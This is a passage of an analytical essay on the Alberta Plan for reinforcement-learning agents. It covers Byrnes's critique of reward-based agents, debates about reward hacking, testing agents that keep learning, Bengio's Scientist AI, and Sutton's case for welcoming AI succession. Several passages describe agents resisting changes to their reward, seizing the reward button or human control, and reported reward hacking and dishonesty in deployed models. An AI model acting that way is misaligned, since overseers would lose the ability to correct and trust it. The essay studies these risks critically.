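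The most important claim in his argument is that every combination is dangerous, and he supports it with examples rather than a proof. Silver and Sutton could answer that no single combination has to be safe forever, as long as feedback replaces it before it does much harm. But the agent would have to accept the replacement. An agent that cares about the current combination has a reason to prevent the change, and one that cares about the feedback itself has a reason to control the person who gives it. Silver and Sutton don't explain why a capable agent would do neither.

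Byrnes is less worried about today's language models because he thinks they get most of their behaviour from imitating human text, so if a model seems kind, that is at least some evidence that it is. Seeming kind would not be evidence of kindness in an agent that learned almost everything from reward. If he is right, the Alberta Plan's preference for experience over human data has a safety drawback that the paper doesn't discuss.

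He doesn't think the problem is impossible. Human brains also learn from reward, and many people end up caring about others, so he suspects that a suitable reward function exists. He is trying to work out how the brain's social instincts produce that concern for others, and admits that he has no answer yet. He also considers rewarding only short-term results, which would give an agent less reason to seize power. But that would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want, and he reluctantly agrees with them that human-level AI probably needs it.

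### Would reward hacking stop progress first?

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested, more hopefully, that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at board games, where the rules make cheating on the reward practically impossible, but most real work has no such safeguard. The commenter imagined a million AI researchers whose training rewards them for papers that look good but are unsound. Their research would stall until someone fixed the reward, and the same fix might then help with alignment.

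Byrnes replied that there is an easy way to get useful work from an AI without solving the problem. A person is given a button that delivers the reward and told to press it only when they are sure they won't regret it, though this method fails once the AI can seize the button. An owner who wants an AI to earn a billion dollars can wait until the money is in the bank and someone has checked how it got there. The owner needn't understand the work, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

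The commenter objected that an AI able to earn a billion dollars could probably seize the button, so the owner must already have solved much of the problem. Byrnes answered that the owner could choose a smaller project or guard the button better. He added that the button would not work for alignment research, because it would reward the AI for convincing people that it had a solution, and experts already disagree about which alignment arguments are correct. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much easier it is to check work than to do it.

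Byrnes has the stronger argument about commercial work, where customers can often judge the result. Another commenter described the remaining danger well. Patches for reward hacking will probably work until AI reaches some level of ability. In the worst case, they last long enough for AI to automate AI research but fail before it can automate alignment research.

Companies have also sold useful models without solving the problem. To show how easily reward hacking arises, the first commenter cited the behaviour of two of these, the 2025 language models o3 from OpenAI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Byrnes expected the companies to correct o3's dishonesty soon, without any new ideas. He added that he, like Silver and Sutton, was talking about future agents that rely much more on learning from reward.

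### Testing an agent that never stops changing

Continual learning poses another problem that neither the plan nor the 2025 essay resolves. When a model's weights are fixed, developers can safety-test the same system that people will use. An agent built according to the plan keeps learning after the test, so its weights, and perhaps its subtasks, will have changed by the next day. It could also forget cautious behaviour it had learned, just as it can forget old skills.

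Byrnes acknowledges in the comments that continual learning has an advantage here too. When the agent tries something unfamiliar, it learns from the result, so the situation stops being unfamiliar. He names two exceptions, irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. Both matter for safety. An agent that avoids something harmless because it wrongly expects a bad result won't discover its mistake, and one that does something irreversible may discover its mistake too late.

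Developers could save a copy of the agent at intervals, test the copy and return to an earlier version if it failed. But to be sure of what they were releasing, they would have to stop the agent from learning until the tests were over. The Alberta Plan allows exceptions to its rule that the agent should treat every moment alike. A pause for testing would be a sensible exception, but the plan does not propose one.

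### AI without agency

Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and his colleagues argue for a more drastic response in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which is to avoid building such agents. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it to achieve goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty.

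In 2023, Taproot Edmonton reported that Sutton wanted to create "Agent AI", which he contrasted with "Tool AI". The assistant in step 12 of the plan comes closest to a tool, at least in its first version, but even that assistant would be made from the parts of a reward-maximizing agent.

Scientist AI would avoid the problem of choosing a reward for an agent, but it would lack the independent action that the plan is meant to produce. It also would not stop others from building agents. Bengio and his colleagues therefore suggest a second use for it, as a guardrail that estimates the risk that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

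## Sutton's views on AI succession and their bearing on the plan

Sutton expects powerful machines with goals of their own, or people enhanced by them, to end up with most of the world's power. This transfer of control is usually called AI succession, and he encourages people to feel good about it. Bengio would prefer that nobody built such machines.

Sutton gave at least two talks on AI succession in mid-2023, a year after the plan first appeared. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton questioned whether AI should always share human goals at a University of Toronto conference that June. He thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He argued that people live together peacefully with goals that only partly agree, and saw no reason why AI systems couldn't do the same. He suggested treating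 some of them as citizens rather than tools and said that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical, but he would not extend this freedom to every system, naming self-driving vehicles as an exception. About two weeks later he gave a keynote in Shanghai titled "AI Succession", according to a list of his talks on the blog fishpoint.

### The argument that succession will happen

Sutton gave a compact version of his argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025. It has four premises:

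1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

The first premise describes the present and the others are predictions. None of them concerns whether succession would be good, and Sutton said that the possibilities include bad outcomes. His conclusion is broader than the word "succession" suggests, because he expects power to pass either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". The prediction therefore covers both a future in which people improve their own minds and stay in charge and a future with no people in it.

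Patel accepted all four premises, but the first and fourth are open to doubt. Countries can restrict a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987, during the Cold War, they agreed to cut back ozone-destroying chemicals. AI would be much harder to restrict because it is worth more and is easier to hide, but the first premise alone doesn't show that restricting it is impossible. The fourth premise fits the history of humans and other animals better than it fits politics, where the cleverest people seldom rule. A superintelligent machine would have to seek power, or people would have to hand it over. Competition might push people to do so, but that claim is separate from the fourth premise and needs its own support.

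In May 2023 Sutton dismissed the fear that tools such as ChatGPT would turn into independent agents on their own. "It doesn't happen by chance, it takes a lot of work," he said, according to Taproot Edmonton. This makes succession look less automatic, since it would depend on what researchers and their funders choose to do over many years. Sutton can reply that somebody will always choose to do the work, but the timing remains open. In July 2026 he told Jin Yezi (金叶子, 2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that the industry's median estimate for the arrival of general intelligence was 2040, but that it could come ten years earlier or twenty years later. People who want a pause or safety rules are mostly trying to influence when it arrives and in what form, and the four premises don't settle either question.

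### The argument that it would be good

Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from these premises. One is that building a mind would be a great scientific success, after people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own.

Sutton also asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", whose history he describes as a passage from dust to stars, planets, life and now designed things. In his account, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. But designers understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways, and designed AIs could go on to design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud to begin this "age of design", a phrase he also used in the title of a 2025 conference talk, *The Era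 of Experience & The Age of Design*.

This contrast doesn't fit Sutton's intended agent very well, because in one respect the agent would be more like a child than a building. An Oak agent would form its own concepts and subtasks, so its builders could understand the learning procedure completely and still not know what the agent had learned or was trying to do.

A major transition can also be a disaster for those it affects, as the asteroid was for the dinosaurs. Sigal Samuel objects to the cosmic standpoint in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a Vox article about the wider movement in favour of succession. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that there is no cosmic vantage point from which to assign it. Since humans have always changed themselves and will go on doing so, she doesn't think people should simply defend humanity as it is, but she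 thinks they are entitled to judge the change by what it does to them.

Patel raised a similar objection to Sutton's claim that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel said that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis because of that kinship. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that he is open to change because he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel responded that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what would replace him.

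Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to it because "we are here first". He thinks people do better to pursue local goals, such as looking after their own lives and families, because attempts to dictate the whole future lead to conflict. This is a reason for modesty about grand plans, but it leaves open Patel's question about what kind of change is coming. People can have good reason to care whether a new ruler is kind even if they have no say over who rules.

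### Raising AI like a child

Patel then made a more modest proposal, that people could try to teach AI to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Good parents do this for their children without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone agrees on. Patel said there probably aren't, but that parents manage without them. Sutton partly accepted this, and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

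He has since described a project along these lines, a "robot kindergarten" that OpenMind, his non-profit group, is working on with a Chinese company in Beijing. Sturdy robots there can learn by trial and error for months without breaking. He told Jin that the idea is to treat robots as individuals with the potential to grow, and to nurture them until they can join human society and serve it.

Byrnes argues that upbringing may not be enough, because almost all children are born with social drives that make them care about other people and want to fit in. A reward-maximizing agent would have none unless its reward function supplied them. Byrnes compares the likely result to psychologists' attempts to teach empathy to sociopaths, who mostly learn to fake it better. Sutton's comparison with children depends on these social drives, which Byrnes thinks are the hardest part of childhood to reproduce.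 The kindergarten could still teach robots useful skills, and researchers might learn from it how such agents behave as they mature.

### Centralized control

At Amii's annual conference in Edmonton in May 2025, Sutton objected to calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power, according to Hemmadi's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* (2025). He regards these measures as centralized control driven by fear, and compared them to restrictions on speech and to tariffs. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes his alternative, "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Hemmadi contrasts him with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the leading figures at Canada's two other national AI institutes, who both worry that AI could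 have catastrophic consequences.

Sutton explained his reasoning more fully in Heidelberg that September, in an interview with the Bulgarian news agency BTA, *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025). The reporter asked about a proposed United Nations framework for artificial general intelligence, which Sutton, who holds libertarian views, strongly opposed. He said it was far too early to regulate and asked who would be in charge, answering that it would be some government, and perhaps Donald Trump. He would rather live in a world like a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none dominates, because he believes dystopia follows whenever one does.

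Concentrated power is a real danger, and some of the people who fear AI most fear that too. But Sutton groups together very different measures. A worldwide limit on computing power might need a strong international authority to enforce it, but countries can set safety requirements without one. Many countries separately require carmakers to crash-test their cars, and none has come to dominate the others by doing so.

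In a Shanghai keynote the same month, Sutton said that fear of AI is exaggerated and that certain organizations and people stoke it because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The same argument applies equally to Sutton, who now runs an AI company that safety rules might slow down, and neither side's interests show whether the fear is justified.

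Sutton has also argued for openness on safety grounds, telling Jin that making advanced knowledge more transparent lowers the risk of misuse. He accepts, though, that his company will need to patent some of its ideas in the short term. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but it also helps anyone who wants to misuse the technology, and Sutton didn't explain why the first effect should be larger.

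### Cooperation between unequal parties

The coral reef, a world without a dominant force, is hard to reconcile with Sutton's fourth premise, that the most intelligent things always gain resources and power. If the premise is true, such a world is unlikely to last. It might survive if many AI systems of similar strength kept each other in check, but that wouldn't necessarily protect humans from any of them.

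Byrnes argues from the example of Europeans in the Americas. The Europeans could have gained from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Many Native Americans helped the Europeans and made alliances with them, and the Europeans later broke the treaties. Parties that care only about their own goals will cooperate as long as they benefit from it, and one of them may stop benefiting once it can take what it wants.

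In a more hopeful example, Byrnes points out that working adults could band together to kill their pets and their frail, retired parents and take their belongings, but don't because they like having them around. He concludes that humans could do well alongside far more capable machines if the machines cared about them, which makes Sutton's hopes depend on solving the alignment problem.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who debated Sutton in Toronto in 2023, was less worried. According to Rifat, he claimed that the historical record contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said his aim was to find approaches that avoid dominance. But humans hunted the great auk to extinction and have wiped out many other species by destroying their habitats, usually without meaning to. An AI could do the same to people without hating them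 or even thinking about them much.

In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether AIs are really threatening anyone, since "They don't even exist yet", or whether people are projecting their fear of outsiders onto them. Byrnes replied that Sutton himself reasons about the algorithms of future AIs to predict how they will learn, so he can hardly object when others do the same to predict what those AIs will want.

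Byrnes suspects that Sutton sees only two options: to build superintelligence as fast as possible and perhaps go extinct, or to prevent it forever through a worldwide dictatorship. Byrnes calls this an "outrageously false dichotomy", since people could also try to build AI that treats them well. He reads Sutton as describing human extinction as a likely part of the future he hopes for, yet Sutton denies "arguing in favor of human extinction". Byrnes thinks the dichotomy would explain this, because Sutton would then see extinction as bad, but less bad than permanent tyranny. He therefore considers Sutton mistaken rather than "omnicidal".

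Some of Sutton's other remarks support his denial. In 2023, according to Taproot Edmonton, he predicted that good and bad things would continue to happen, "but mostly good things". In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, a host asked Sutton whether humans would become irrelevant if his company succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," he said. He predicted a more exciting world for humans but didn't say what would keep them relevant.

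### Who has agreed to it

Jan Kulveit discusses consent to AI succession in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), which quotes Sutton's comparison of AIs to children. Kulveit argues that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so succession would mainly have to come about through force or trickery. In Kulveit's view, a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over power, but people today have no right to make that decision for all future generations.

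He also accuses supporters of switching between the modest claim that some form of succession may happen and may even be desirable, and the bolder claim that whatever form arrives by default will be good. Sutton's argument has the same gap, because his four premises allow for terrible outcomes but his call for pride makes sense only if the outcome is good.

Most of Kulveit's post is about why such ideas spread. He suggests that they appeal to people who build AI by easing the discomfort of working on something dangerous and letting them see themselves as heroes. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't affect whether succession would be good, which he deliberately leaves for his appendix.

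In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) raises the issue of consent even for optimistic scenarios. She describes meeting people in San Francisco's AI industry who hope that a benevolent, godlike AI will run the world and keep humans in comfort. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would get to agree to it. Sutton would presumably dislike a single ruling AI as much as she does, but her question about consent also applies to his coral reef.

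Sutton wants change to be voluntary, but if succession is inevitable, people who don't want it have no way to refuse. He might mean that each step will be voluntary, as individuals choose to hire AI workers or enhance their own minds. But someone who made none of those choices could still lose their job and influence because of other people's choices.

### Does the plan share these views?

The twelve steps of the Alberta Plan concern algorithms, and Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski don't argue for AI succession anywhere in the text. An anonymous post on Binance, a cryptocurrency site, misreads the plan as one for transferring power to AI.

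Sutton's views on succession do have some connection to the plan, however. All three authors put their names to the plan's hopeful sentence about the world. Sutton went further in a May 2023 speech promoting a new institute to carry out the plan. Taproot Edmonton quotes him describing humanity's long-standing goal of understanding and improving itself, to the point of creating "new beings that are as intelligent and powerful as we are now". The plan also bears directly on his argument, because it aims to make the second premise true. If it succeeds, it will bring succession closer whether or not its authors want that.

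The plan's last step is an assistant that may serve a human, which is some evidence that the plan is not aimed at AI succession. This evidence is limited because Sutton counts augmented humans among the possible successors. His own description of the plan is stronger evidence. When the Sequoia Capital hosts asked him about it in 2026, he called it a way to break general ideas into smaller chunks, and discussed only continual learning and abstraction.

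The succession argument also appears to be Sutton's alone. He presents it as his own, without attributing it to either co-author. A search for Bowling's views on AI risk found no statement by him. The plan's hopeful sentence doesn't commit Bowling or Pilarski to succession, because someone can believe that more intelligence will be good for the world and still expect humans to remain in control of it.

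The plan may not discuss alignment because three researchers who work on algorithms wrote a plan about algorithms. This is a simpler explanation than Sutton's later views, although a person who finds it arrogant to insist on human goals, and who distrusts anyone who tries to take control, does have less reason to look for ways of controlling AI. Other researchers can use the plan's methods and reject succession entirely. Sutton's views matter more for how he carries out the plan himself, since he will have a say in what reward his company's agents get and whether anyone pauses their learning to test them.
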